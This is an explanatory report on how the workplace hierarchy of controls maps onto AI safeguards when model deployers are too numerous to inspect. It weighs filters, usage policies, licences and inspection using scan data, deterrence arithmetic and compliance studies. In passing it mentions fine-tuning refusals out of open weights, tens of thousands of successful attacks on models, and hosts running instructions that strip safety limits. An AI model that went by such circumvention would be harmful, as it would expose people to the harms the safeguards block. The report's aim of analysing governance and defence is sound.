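# Engineering controls and usage policies for AI when deployers are too numerous to inspect

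## What is the hierarchy of controls, and how does it apply to AI?

The hierarchy of controls ranks safety measures by how reliably they protect people. Safety staff in factories, laboratories and hospitals use it to decide what to try first. Measures that eliminate a danger rank highest, while gloves and respirators rank lowest because they depend on workers putting them on properly every time.

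This ranking is awkward to apply to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations do it. But a very large number of companies, public bodies and individuals use the models, and neither regulators nor the companies that train them can inspect every user. Most users instead get a page of rules, which is near the bottom of the hierarchy. How much of the protection can move higher, into the model, the service around it or the chips it runs on, and how much has to stay with the people who use it?

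### The five levels

The best-known version comes from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US research institute for workplace safety. NIOSH belongs to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls* sets out five levels, best first:

1. Elimination removes the hazard at its source. A workshop stops using a toxic chemical.
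2. Substitution puts something safer in its place. A printer swaps solvent-based inks for plant-based ones.
3. Engineering controls keep the hazard from reaching the worker. Ventilation draws the fumes away.
4. Administrative controls change how people work. A manager rotates staff so that nobody spends long near the fumes.
5. Personal protective equipment shields the individual. The worker wears a respirator.

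Controls that depend less on continued human effort rank higher. Once a toxic chemical is removed, workers don't have to do anything more to protect themselves from it. With a respirator, someone has to choose the right model, train the wearer, inspect it and replace worn parts for as long as the hazard lasts. Engineering controls tend to cost more at the start than the levels below them but less to run, especially where they protect many workers. Elimination and substitution are hard to fit into an existing process but may be the cheapest options at the design stage. CDC still includes the lower levels because employers need them while they install something better, and sometimes nothing better exists.

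Other versions of the hierarchy split the levels differently. In *The Hierarchy of Controls as a Risk Management Tool*, Johnson (2024) calls the NIOSH pyramid one version of a flexible concept, but she still ranks warnings, procedures and protective equipment lowest because they depend on what workers do.

Engineering controls also differ among themselves. According to CDC, the most effective ones have five properties:

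1. They form part of the equipment's original design.
2. They remove or block the hazard at its source, before it reaches the worker.
3. They prevent users from modifying or interfering with them.
4. They need minimal action from the user.
5. They work without getting in the way of the job.

For AI, the hardest of these requirements to meet is probably preventing users from modifying the control. A steel cage around a saw takes tools and time to remove, and the next visitor will see that it is missing. Software safeguards can often be removed easily and without visible signs.

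### The version for products

Unlike an employer who orders staff to wear goggles, the maker of a pressure cooker can't check whether people follow its instructions. Product safety therefore has its own, shorter ranking, set out in *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish for people who draft technical standards. Designers must first make the product inherently safe, then add guards and protective devices if too much risk remains, and only then turn to information for users, such as warnings and instructions. According to the guide, protective features inherent in the product are likely to go on working, whereas guards can fail or be bypassed and users may ignore instructions. A manufacturer may not use a warning label as a substitute for the first two steps.

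Two further points in ISO/IEC's guide carry over to AI. The first is "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. Designers have to plan for such misuse rather than treat it as the customer's fault. The second is that risks are often easier to control at work than at home, because workplaces have training, procedures and compulsory equipment that homes may lack.

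A company that trains an AI model is much more like the maker of the pressure cooker than like the employer, because it never sees the premises where its product is used. Its buyers are also poorly placed to control the risks themselves. In *Exploring Approaches to Keep an AI-Enabled Workplace Safe for Workers*, Howard and Schulte agree that removing an AI system's risks before anyone deploys it fits the principle of prevention through design. But they expect that employers and safety staff would find it technically burdensome to verify a system's safety themselves. Howard directed NIOSH, the institute behind the pyramid, when he wrote this.

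### How AI models reach the people who use them

A *developer* is an organisation that trains a model and decides how to release it. Training produces the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. A *deployer* is any organisation or person that uses a model in a product, service or workflow, such as a bank with a customer chatbot or a student with a short script. Most deployers are small, each accounts for little use, and nobody routinely checks them. These small deployers make up the *long tail of deployers*.

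What a developer can still control depends on how it releases the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a range of options. The most closed option is to let nobody outside the company use the model. A less closed option is to let people use it only through a particular application, such as a chatbot. Many developers also offer an *API*, which lets deployers' own software send requests to a model that stays on the provider's computers. Some let deployers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) through the API. The most open option is to release an *open-weight model*, whose weights anyone can download.

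Deployers who download a model's weights can use *self-hosting*, which means running the model on their own or rented computers, out of the developer's view. Most of the usual reasons are ordinary. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists sensitive data that must stay on the premises, places without reliable internet, languages that commercial developers neglect, and security teams that want to study attacks on their own machines. A website can later take the model down, which stops many casual users, but the developer cannot recall copies that people have already saved or force a correction onto them.

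This makes the API an important *control point*, a place in the supply chain where one party's action affects many deployers at once. When deployers host the model themselves, the developer loses that control point and has only its *usage policy*, the written rules in its terms of service or licence about what people may use the model for.

### Mapping the levels onto AI

For AI, elimination means not training a dangerous capability into a model, or not releasing a model that has one. A developer might, for example, leave certain virology papers out of the training data. Substitution means using a narrower model where it will do the job. A firm that needs recordings transcribed can use a speech model instead of a general assistant that also writes code. CDC's caution about substitutes applies here too, because the replacement may bring its own risks.

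Engineering controls include filters that check a model's inputs and outputs, and limits on access, such as keeping the weights on the provider's servers. They also include "sandboxing", which confines an AI agent (a model that takes actions by itself) so that it cannot, for example, post to the internet or edit a computer's files. Usage policies, licences, staff training and audits are administrative controls. A rule that a person must approve the model's output is usually an administrative control too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that human reviewers tend to trust the system too much, and that nobody has time to review the outputs of a chat application with millions of users.

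Protective equipment, the lowest level of the hierarchy, corresponds to defences held by the people exposed to harm, such as a hospital's plan for recovering from a cyberattack or lessons in recognising faked video. AI policy calls this societal resilience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which lead writers Casper, Mindermann and Galeev prepared with more than 100 contributors, raised resilience to a fourth pillar of its research agenda, arguing that growing misuse and malfunctions show that prevention alone is insufficient. A factory inspector would regard heavy reliance on respirators as a sign that a control higher in the hierarchy had failed. For open-weight models, fewer of those higher controls are available, so society has to rely more on resilience.

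*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) starts from Guide 51 instead of the NIOSH pyramid and orders AI safeguards by where they act. Safeguards in the training data come first because they are closest to inherently safe design. Next come changes to the model's behaviour, then monitoring and filters around the model, and finally measures in the wider ecosystem, such as documentation and incident reports. The paper acknowledges that this order fits only loosely. Data filtering seems able to keep complex scientific knowledge out of a model but works less well on simple tendencies such as toxic language. "Unlearning", which tries to remove a harmful capability after training, suppresses it in most situations, but determined users can bring it back. Monitoring mainly detects trouble and helps only if someone then acts. Documentation does not reduce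 risk directly. A safeguard's position in this order is therefore a first guess at its reliability, which testing may overturn.

Some safeguards don't clearly belong to one level of the hierarchy. Refusal training, for example, teaches a model to decline harmful requests, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training favours the kind they rate highly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the formal case for an AI system's safety, discusses refusal training under hazard elimination, as an attempt that leaves some risk behind, and likens guardrails to protective equipment. Ziosi and colleagues treat refusal training as an engineering control on the model. Their classification is better because elimination would remove the dangerous knowledge, while a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still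 hold that knowledge and will reveal it if the refusal fails.

Identity checks are harder to place in the hierarchy. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*, a database of 831 measures drawn from 13 frameworks, lists them under "access management", together with API-only access and acceptable use policies. API-only access prevents deployers from obtaining the weights, whatever their intentions, while an acceptable use policy is something they may not have read. An identity check falls between the two. It blocks applicants without papers, but it relies on staff or software to judge documents correctly, and an applicant can pass it with a borrowed identity.

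Such disputes also occur outside AI. In *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* (Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2017), two researchers sorted 42 safety measures from British hospitals into the NIOSH levels and agreed on 85.7% of them before discussion.

### Two questions in one pyramid

Part of the confusion is that the hierarchy combines the kind of control with the number of parties who must act for it to work. In a single workshop, the two are usually linked, because an engineering control such as ventilation requires only the employer to install it, while protective equipment such as respirators requires all forty workers to wear it. With AI, you can't infer how many parties must act from the kind of control.

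Public health offers a clearer way to think about this. *Why Are Some Population Interventions for Diet and Obesity More Equitable* (Adams, Mytton and colleagues, 2016) classifies health measures by how broadly they target the population and how much effort each person must make to benefit. Its example is folic acid, which women need around the time they conceive. A leaflet works only if a woman sees it, reads it, understands it, buys the supplement and takes it. If a fifth of the women drop out at each step, an assumption the paper uses for illustration, about a third end up protected. If millers add folic acid to all commercial flour, the main step left for women is to keep eating bread, and the same assumption leaves 80% protected. Both measures target the whole population, but they differ in how many people have to act.

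The same comparison for AI separates safeguards that the pyramid would put on one level:

| Safeguard | Kind of control | Who must act for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Developer leaves hazardous material out of the training data | Elimination | The developer |
| Provider filters every request to its API | Engineering | The provider |
| Developer publishes an optional filter beside its open weights | Engineering | Every deployer |
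| Provider closes accounts that break its usage policy | Administrative | The provider, once it notices |
| Licence forbids certain uses of open weights | Administrative | Every deployer |
| Public learns to recognise faked voices | Defence by those exposed | Every person at risk |
| DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences | Defence by those exposed | Every supplier |

An optional filter is an engineering control, but across the long tail of deployers it works much like written advice, because each deployer must choose to use it. A usage policy backed by account closures is an administrative control, but only one party has to enforce it. When deployers are too numerous to inspect, the number of parties that must act, shown in the last column, is often a better guide to whether a control will work than its level in the hierarchy.

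### How far to trust the order

The order of the hierarchy rests mainly on reasoning about reliability, and direct evidence supports only a coarse version of it. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies covering 120 interventions. Engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches did, especially when they worked without any "decision-to-use" at the workplace. Hospital devices designed to prevent needlestick injuries were a particularly strong example. Training had little effect without other measures. But the review counted elimination and substitution as engineering controls, so it cannot show that either works better than other engineering controls, such as a good guard. It found only two studies of administrative controls, too few for any conclusion. There is therefore good evidence that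 built-in measures work better than attempts to change individual behaviour, but the exact five-step order is closer to a sensible convention.

Liberati and colleagues go further and doubt that the ranking is useful in hospitals at all. Of their 42 measures, 35 counted as administrative and therefore "weak", including new staff roles and structured handovers between shifts. They object that the hierarchy ranks measures by presumed effectiveness and ignores how well a measure is designed and whether it fits the hazard. If patients come to harm because staff don't know a procedure, teaching the procedure may do more than any device. The objection also has merit for AI. A developer's filter cannot detect whether a landlord is using a model's summaries to turn tenants away unfairly, but a well-designed rule for landlords might catch it.

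Some AI deployers try to defeat a safeguard because they want the harm it prevents, and refining the levels of the hierarchy does not remove this problem. Workplace hazards such as fumes are not adversarial, and workers who defeat machine guards usually do so to get the job done faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, and finds that monitoring and filters prevent many accidental harms but are less dependable against people who are trying to break them. Scale makes these attacks more serious, because a torn respirator endangers one worker, whereas a trick that gets past a model's refusals may work in every product built on that model. Engineers use the term *common-mode failure* for a single flaw that defeats the same safeguard everywhere it is used.

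Deliberate attacks can reverse Guide 51's order. The guide puts inherent design first because it lasts, but a deployer who has downloaded a model's weights can fine-tune its refusals away. That deployer cannot alter a filter on the provider's server, which the guide would rank lower, as a guard. The key property of a safeguard inside an open-weight model is its *tamper resistance*, the effort it takes to undo the safeguard once someone has the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes safeguards on released weights as relatively easy to remove in general, and reports that careful filtering of the training data currently resists tampering best.

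## Why does inspection fail when there are very many deployers?

Nobody knows how many deployers there are. The best partial count comes from *Silent Brothers*, a 2026 study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, with Censys, a firm that maps devices on the internet. They scanned for computers running Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. The scan found machines, or "hosts", where somebody had made that change.

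Over 293 days, the scan recorded 7.23 million sightings of 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries and on 4,032 separately run networks. SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse* reports that about 30% were in China and just over 20% in the United States. Of all the hosts, 36% appeared only once, while about 23,000 (13%) accounted for nearly 76% of the sightings.

Just over 48% of the hosts advertised "tool calling", which lets a model run code or operate other software as well as write text. Some of these hosts may have had no tools connected, since a model can support tool calling without them. The scan also found 201 hosts running standard instructions that told the model to drop its safety limits. SentinelLABS treats this number as a minimum because the scan could read only the instructions that hosts exposed. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common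 model families, in that order, however the researchers weighted the count.

An inspector would have trouble finding the owners. The researchers could not classify 19% of the hosts by type of network, or 16% under a different grouping. The share of hosts whose owners can't be identified is probably higher, because knowing that an address belongs to a home broadband company doesn't identify the customer, and 56% of the hosts were on fixed telecom networks of this general kind.

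The number of hosts also differs from the number of deployers, since one company may run fifty hosts and one host may serve a whole university department. A home connection whose address changes every week could be counted as several hosts, which may explain some of the hosts that appeared once. But the scan missed people who keep Ollama's default setting, run models with other software or use an API, so 175,108 is probably far too low as an estimate of all deployers.

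Figures from the companies that supply models give a rough idea of how many deployers there are. OpenAI (2025) reported in October 2025 that 4 million software developers had built something with its products, and that its API was handling 6 billion tokens (fragments of words) a minute. Most of these developers are deployers, since they build on a model that OpenAI trained. The total covers only one company, although it also includes people who built something once and gave up.

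Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main website for sharing downloadable models, counted 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. According to the analyst firm theCUBE Research, the number of models grew from 2.43 million in January 2026 to 2.96 million by August, or by more than 2,000 a day. An inspectorate would need a sizeable staff just to read the description of each new model, and it would still not know who was using the models or for what.

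### How large a fine would have to be

Inspection protects people by correcting the breaches that inspectors find and by deterring other deployers from breaking the rules. With millions of deployers, inspectors can correct only a tiny share of breaches, so the protection depends almost entirely on deterrence.

The standard economic account of that fear is Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a paper first published in 1968. Becker assumes that people break a rule when they expect to do better by breaking it than by using their time and money in some other way. An offender gains *Y* from the offence, faces a probability *p* of conviction, and suffers a punishment worth *f* in money if convicted. The expected value of the offence is then

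*p* × U(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × U(*Y*),

where U is how much the offender values a given sum. Raising either *p* or *f* makes the offence less attractive.

For a deployer, it helps to split the probability in two. An inspector has to turn up, with probability *p*, and then has to find the breach, with probability *d*. Suppose the fine is *F* and complying costs *c*. A deployer who ignores the rule saves *c* and expects to lose *p* × *d* × *F*. If it cares only about average gains and losses, fear will make it comply only when

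*p* × *d* × *F* > *c*.

Suppose the number of deployers, *N*, grows while the inspectorate still makes *I* visits a year. Each deployer's chance of a visit is *I*/*N*, so the fine needed to deter a breach is *c* × *N* / (*I* × *d*), which rises in direct proportion to *N*. The table uses invented figures: 1,000 visits a year (*I*), a 50% chance that a visit uncovers the breach (*d*), and a compliance cost of $5,000 a year (*c*).

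| Number of deployers | Chance of a visit in a year | Fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | $100,000 |
| 175,000 | 0.57% | $1.75 million |
| 4 million | 0.025% | $40 million |

An inspector may have less than an even chance of finding the breach. A factory inspector can see that a saw has no guard, but a deployer who has switched off a filter can switch it back on when the inspector arrives. Unless the software keeps a reliable log, nothing will show that the filter was ever off.

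Larger fines may not make up for rare inspections. Becker shows that if offenders care only about the average outcome, society saves money by letting the probability of conviction fall close to zero and raising the punishment to match, because policing costs more than fines do. But he also cites estimates for seven kinds of serious crime in the United States, in which raising the probability of conviction usually deterred more crime than raising the punishment by the same proportion. Businesses may respond differently, but if they respond in the same way, a very large fine that is rarely imposed will deter less than Becker's theory predicts.

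A more basic difficulty is that many deployers could not pay. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares making people pay for the harm they cause with regulating them beforehand. The considerations that decide between the two include the possibility that the people responsible can't pay in full and the chance that nobody will sue them. Fines have the same two weaknesses. A fine of $1.75 million deters a freelancer with $50,000 to lose no more than a fine of $50,000 does. With the same costs as in the table, the regulator would have to visit one deployer in five every year to deter that freelancer, which means 35,000 visits for 175,000 deployers. If the regulator cannot find out who the deployer is, *p* is zero and no fine will work.

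Shavell (1984) argues in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, that using both methods together is generally better than using either alone. Regulators know too little about the risks to set the right rules, while liability deters less when victims don't sue or injurers can't pay. Combining the two works well for a bank that uses AI to assess loans, because the bank is easy to find and has assets. It helps less with the long tail of deployers. Regulation can act before any harm occurs, so it doesn't depend on whether a deployer can pay damages, but somebody still has to find and check each deployer to enforce a rule addressed to deployers.

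### What workplace inspection achieves

Workplace safety regulators have had too many workplaces to inspect for decades. The United States has 1,651 inspectors, 618 federal and 1,033 state, for 12 million workplaces, according to figures from the union federation AFL-CIO cited in *Navigating the OSHA Enforcement Gap as Inspector Levels Hit Record Lows* (Gaulin, 2026). The federal inspectors work for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which at current staffing would need 191 years to visit every workplace in its jurisdiction once. There are 5.0 inspectors for every million workers, the lowest ratio in at least 45 years, according to Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz Practitioner Fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*.

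The ratio has worsened as the number of workplaces has grown. When the federation issued its first report 35 years ago, federal inspectors would have needed 84 years to visit every workplace once, according to *10 Facts About the State of Workplace Safety in the US* by ASSP, a professional body for safety specialists. Since then, the number of establishments under OSHA has risen by 85% while its budget has fallen by 10%, according to the 2026 report, as quoted by Common Dreams. Visits can also drop quickly when a government changes its priorities. Sullivan and O'Brien (2026), in *Workplace Inspections by OSHA Dropped Over a Six-Month Period of 2025*, report 20% fewer inspections than in the same months of 2024.

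In Wisconsin, the AFL-CIO puts the average penalty for a serious violation at $4,396 and the time OSHA would need to inspect every workplace at 131 years. If every visit uncovered one serious violation, then by the formula an employer who ignored the rules could expect to pay about $34 a year, which is less than almost any safety measure costs. The estimate is rough, because inspectors don't choose workplaces at random and can cite several violations at once, but even ten times that sum would deter very little.

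Yet American workplaces have become much safer. OSHA's *Commonly Used Statistics* reports that worker deaths fell from about 38 a day in 1970 to 15 a day in 2023, and that injuries and illnesses fell from 10.9 per 100 workers in 1972 to 2.4 in 2023. Fear of a $34 loss cannot explain much of that. Employers have other reasons to comply. They lose time and money when a worker is injured, they face questions from insurers and complaints from unions, and most people don't want to hurt anyone. Machines also come with better guards.

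This is the best reason to think the formula is too pessimistic about AI, since many deployers will follow a sensible rule without any threat. But deployers have fewer of the other incentives to comply than employers do. An employer knows at once when a saw cuts off a worker's finger, and bears part of the cost, while a deployer may never learn that its chatbot gave a stranger bad medical advice. Deployers who intend harm, whom the formula describes best, are also the least likely to comply out of conscience.

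With so many deployers, it would be hard to do more than OSHA does. Deterring those freelancers would take 35,000 visits a year, slightly more than the 34,696 inspections federal OSHA carried out in fiscal 2024 across every industry it covers.

### When one failure is enough

Patchy compliance matters much more for some harms than for others. With spam, for example, if each of *N* deployers has a probability *q* of misusing a model in a given year, and each case does damage *h*, the expected damage is *N* × *q* × *h*. A usage policy that halves misuse halves the damage. It doesn't matter much that half the offenders carry on, since each adds only a little damage. The same is true of most fraud, plagiarism and fake reviews, so a rule that is easy to introduce and works half the time may be well worth having for these harms.

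Now take a harm so severe that one case is a disaster, such as the release of an engineered pathogen. What matters then is whether it happens at all. Each deployer avoids it with probability 1 − *q*. If the deployers act independently, all of them avoid it with probability (1 − *q*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

Suppose there are 175,000 deployers, borrowing the number of hosts in the scan, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster in a year. That chance and the effects of the two safeguards below are invented, and nobody has measured them. The chance of at least one disaster in the year is then about 83%. If a usage policy halves each deployer's chance, the overall chance falls only to 58%. If a built-in control cuts each deployer's chance tenfold, the overall chance falls to 16%.

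Halving the risk per deployer does so little because the chance of at least one disaster depends almost entirely on *N* × *q*, the expected number of disasters, which starts at 1.75. When that number is well above one, most of the reduction comes from preventing second and third disasters. The gain also disappears if the number of deployers doubles while the policy halves *q*, which returns the chance to 83%. With the original number of deployers, a safeguard would have to cut the risk per deployer about 174-fold to lower the chance to 1%.

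The result depends on the value of *q*, which is invented. If *q* is 1 in 100 million, the chance of a disaster is about 0.2%, and halving *q* halves that chance, as with spam. Anyone who thinks catastrophic misuse of a given model is that unlikely can accept the formula and still be content with a usage policy.

Deployers also differ in how risky they are, so the overall risk depends on the sum of their individual risks. If a few hundred malicious people contribute nearly all of that sum, a policy that everyone else obeys perfectly barely reduces it. Assuming that usage policies halve *q* therefore probably overstates their effect on deliberate disasters. For accidental disasters, the assumption may be about right or even understate the effect, because careless people can learn.

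### When every copy shares the same flaw

The calculation assumes that deployers fail independently. That is reasonable when unconnected deployers ignore the same licence for their own reasons, but not when they rely on the same built-in control, because the copies are identical and one common-mode failure can defeat them all.

The tenfold improvement therefore depends on nobody breaking the control for everyone. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody does, which would put *q* back where it started. The overall chance of a disaster is then 10% of 83% plus 90% of 16%, or about 23%. If the chance of a universal break is 50%, the figure is 49%. The control remains better than the policy, at 58%, until the chance of a universal break reaches about 63%. These numbers are still invented, but they show that built-in controls can be better than a policy even when a universal break is fairly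 likely. A safeguard that skilled users are almost certain to remove within weeks would be worse than the policy.

Shared flaws also make failures more likely to happen together. In the extreme case, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that all 175,000 copies fail at once, and otherwise none do. The expected number of failures is 1.75, the same as if the copies failed independently. The chance of any failure is much lower, but if one copy fails, all 175,000 do. A hospital system or an insurer that could cope with one or two failures a year might not survive that many at once.

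Self-hosted models have much in common. Three families dominate, and SentinelLABS found that 48% of hosts used the same compressed format, Q4_K_M, which shrinks a model to fit on ordinary hardware. A flaw in how models in that format handle certain inputs could expose a large share of hosts at once. Modified versions can spread a flaw further. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, with roughly 180 to 210 added each day. Fine-tuning may remove an inherited flaw, but it can't be relied on to do so by accident.

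The same concentration has an advantage, because if a handful of developers supply most of the models, they can also improve most of them before release. SentinelLABS describes the situation as a "governance inversion", in which responsibility is scattered over thousands of homes and server rooms while nearly everyone depends on the same few laboratories. The moment before release is therefore an unusually good control point, but mistakes made then are unusually serious because the developer can't recall the copies afterwards.

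### Ways to stretch inspection further

A regulator could do better than the formula assumes by concentrating on the most dangerous deployers instead of visiting at random, as any competent inspectorate would. If it could list 2,000 of them, the same 1,000 visits a year would give each a 50% chance of a visit, and with the costs used earlier, a $20,000 fine would be enough to deter them. Inspection should work this way where the regulator can draw up such a list, as with hospitals, banks and large employers, which are already known to several authorities.

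Inspectors need some outward sign of danger to list high-risk deployers. They can tell a fireworks factory from a bookshop by what it buys and what it looks like, but two people who download the same model look alike even if one translates menus and the other writes phishing emails. A deployer planning something terrible will not register as high-risk, and everyone left off the list can work out that inspectors are now even less likely to visit them.

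Complaints can also direct inspectors, since employees often know what happens inside their organisation. They can work well in large organisations, where a whistleblower may have seen internal emails as well as the system. But a complaint doesn't guarantee a visit. ASSP reports that federal inspectors went to the workplace in 40% of formal complaints. A person running a model alone at home has no colleagues who could report them. Victims may not be able to help either, because someone who receives a convincing fake invoice can't tell whether a model wrote it, or which one.

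Automated scanning is more promising. In the Ollama study, two companies monitored 175,108 hosts for most of a year, which no team of human inspectors could have done. Scanning could make inspection almost certain for breaches visible from outside, such as leaving a model open to strangers. It might even correct that breach without a fine, since the easiest way to avoid detection is to restore Ollama's default setting, which also keeps strangers out.

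But the scan showed how hosts were set up, not what people used them for. If a regulator used scanning to catch misuse, the main effect would be to make offenders close the connection and continue in private. Finding a host also does not mean anyone can stop it. A cloud company can shut down a machine that it rents out, and large cloud providers held 32% of the hosts. SentinelLABS points out that there is often no comparable way to stop a computer in somebody's house.

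Download figures are weak evidence that a few large deployers account for most use and that the long tail therefore hardly matters. By August 2026, 1.5% of the models on Hugging Face accounted for 99.2% of downloads, theCUBE Research reports. This shows that people use the same models, but a single popular model may have a million deployers. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of download records for 851,000 models, calls downloads the closest available proxy for adoption, but they are a distant one.

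The logs behind *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) record each download of a file, whether it came from one enthusiast or from a company's server fetching the same file every hour. Most downloads are also of models too small to concern a regulator much. Models with fewer than a billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) account for 83% of all downloads, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's August report.

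The scan offers better support, since 13% of hosts, about 23,000, produced 76% of the sightings. A sighting means that a host was switched on and reachable at the time of the scan, so it is better evidence of persistence than of heavy use. But if sightings did measure use, and regulators could somehow make those 23,000 hosts perfectly safe, spam and other diffuse harms might fall by about three quarters.

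For disasters, the benefit depends on whether a host's risk rises in proportion to its use. If it does, removing 76% of the risk cuts the chance of a disaster in the earlier example from 83% to 34%. If every host is equally risky, however rarely it runs, the chance is still 78% because the other 152,000 hosts remain. The risk of accidents probably does rise with use, because each request is another opportunity for something to go wrong. But a deliberate attack may need only one deployer, working for a few days on a machine that a scanner would detect once or never.

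## How well have usage policies, licences and required audits worked?

Nobody has measured how much misuse a usage policy prevents. Researchers have instead measured which uses the policies forbid, what developers report about enforcing them, whether licence terms carry over when a model passes from one deployer to the next, and how many employers publish the audits New York City requires. Most of these measures show poor results. But several of the worst numbers measure something narrower than they appear to, and the New York law gives employers so much discretion that outsiders often can't tell who is breaking it.

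### Usage policies

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compares the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024 and lists the 127 distinct uses that at least one of them banned. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of these bans, and the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates contained 6. Twenty-six policies explicitly banned misinformation, while only seven banned content about weapons. All 30 also banned anything illegal, so a short policy isn't necessarily lax.

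Developers that released their model weights banned more uses on average (24.5) than those that kept theirs private (20), although they have much less power to enforce a ban. Klyman suggests that this may be part of the reason, since a developer has little to lose from a ban it will never have to enforce. Other possible explanations are that many open-weight developers copy a standard licence with a long list of restrictions, and that the average excludes those with no policy.

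Developers disclosed much less about enforcement than about the rules. Of 14 developers whose transparency reports Klyman cites, ten gave some general account of how they enforced their policies, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they gave users a reason for enforcement actions. Google reported that it had taken no enforcement action under its policy for generative AI. It may have acted against violators under its other terms, but it has so many users that it is hard to believe nobody broke the policy.

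Some developers now publish more about enforcement. OpenAI's October 2025 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, counted more than 40 networks that OpenAI had disrupted since February 2024 for breaking its policies. This count is evidence that the policies have consequences for some offenders, but it can't show what share of offenders OpenAI caught or how many came back with new accounts.

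A more direct test is to try the products deployers have built. OpenAI lets customers make "custom GPTs", versions of ChatGPT with added instructions or files, and offer them to the public in its store. Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues built an automated system that questioned 782 of these chatbots and judged whether their answers broke OpenAI's usage policies (*Towards Safer Chatbots*, 2025). It found signs of a breach in 58.7%. The sample covered romantic, cybersecurity and academic chatbots, which are more likely to break the policies than a recipe assistant is, so the figure doesn't represent the whole store.

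Most of the problems came from behaviour the chatbots inherited from OpenAI's underlying model, and their builders' changes sometimes made it worse. A builder might write harmless instructions for a study assistant and still break the policy because the underlying model will write a student's essay on request. The policy makes the builder responsible, but OpenAI could correct the behaviour in every chatbot at once.

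Companies that distribute other developers' models, such as Amazon through its cloud service, could also enforce the developers' rules for many deployers at once. But Klyman found that Anthropic's policy matched each of the other policies on Amazon's service in fewer than 60% of the 127 categories, so Amazon would have to apply several quite different sets of rules. Software can filter forbidden requests, but Klyman found little evidence that distributors were using it to enforce each developer's policy.

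Strict enforcement would also cause problems, because some of the bans are very broad. Meta's policy for Llama 2 banned uses related to operating heavy machinery if they risked death or injury, but it did not define heavy machinery. A company that used the model to turn spoken instructions into robot commands might have breached the policy. Researchers who attack models to find their weaknesses risk losing their accounts, because none of seven major developers gave them a comprehensive exemption. Holding users responsible for self-harm content makes some sense when they spread it, but very little when they are in distress and ask a chatbot for help.

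### Licences that get lost on the way

An open-weight model's usage policy is usually part of its licence. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face and found that fewer than 650,000 had any licence. Licences with behavioural-use clauses, which forbid things like harassment or making malware, covered 12.1% of models, apparently counting only those with a licence. Ordinary open-source licences, which don't restrict use in this way, covered 61.5%.

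The share is uncertain because many licences are custom documents that researchers have to sort by hand. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) classify 19% of licensed models on the same website as having machine-learning licences, which often contain such clauses. By either count, most models come with no written limits on use from their uploaders.

Jewitt and colleagues mainly studied what happens to a model's licence terms when somebody builds an application with it. They collected the licence details of 1.6 million models, then searched GitHub, where programmers share code, for the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes". To exclude programs that only mentioned a model in a comment, they checked that the code loaded it, which left about 136,000 projects. They then compared each model's licence with the application's.

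Of 362,424 links between a model and an application, 128,568 (35.5%) broke the model's terms according to the researchers' rules. In 85% of these cases, the model had a machine-learning licence and the application had a permissive one, such as the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the code. When the model had a machine-learning licence, the application also had one in only 0.4% of links.

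Suppose a programmer builds a writing assistant on a model whose licence forbids harassment, and publishes the assistant under the MIT licence. A second programmer who adapts the assistant sees only the MIT notice, which permits nearly everything. The model developer's restriction may still apply in law, but it no longer works as a warning because the second programmer never sees it.

The 35.5% figure measures how often licence terms failed to match, not how often people misused the applications. The writing assistant in this example breaks the licence even if everyone uses it to write thank-you letters. The result also depends heavily on the researchers' rules. An older compatibility table gives a violation rate of 1.1% for the same stage, and the European Commission's gives 3.2%. Jewitt and colleagues argue that those tables miss violations because their designers had conventional software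 in mind. The new rules include the requirement, common in machine-learning licences, that an application pass on the model's original terms even if its own code has another licence.

That is a good reason to prefer the new rules, but it doesn't settle every case. Many programs contain no copy of the model, only an instruction to download it from Hugging Face. A programmer could argue that such a program redistributes nothing, and that whoever runs it receives the model from Hugging Face with its licence attached. A court that agreed might count far fewer violations than the researchers did. The study also left out private code, where a company's lawyers may have been more careful about licences, and unpopular models, whose licences probably nobody checked carefully.

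Carelessness explains the pattern better than defiance. For 86.4% of the licence conflicts between models and applications, the researchers' software could suggest a different licence for the application that would have resolved the conflict. People who choose the usual licence for their code without checking the model's would produce similar figures.

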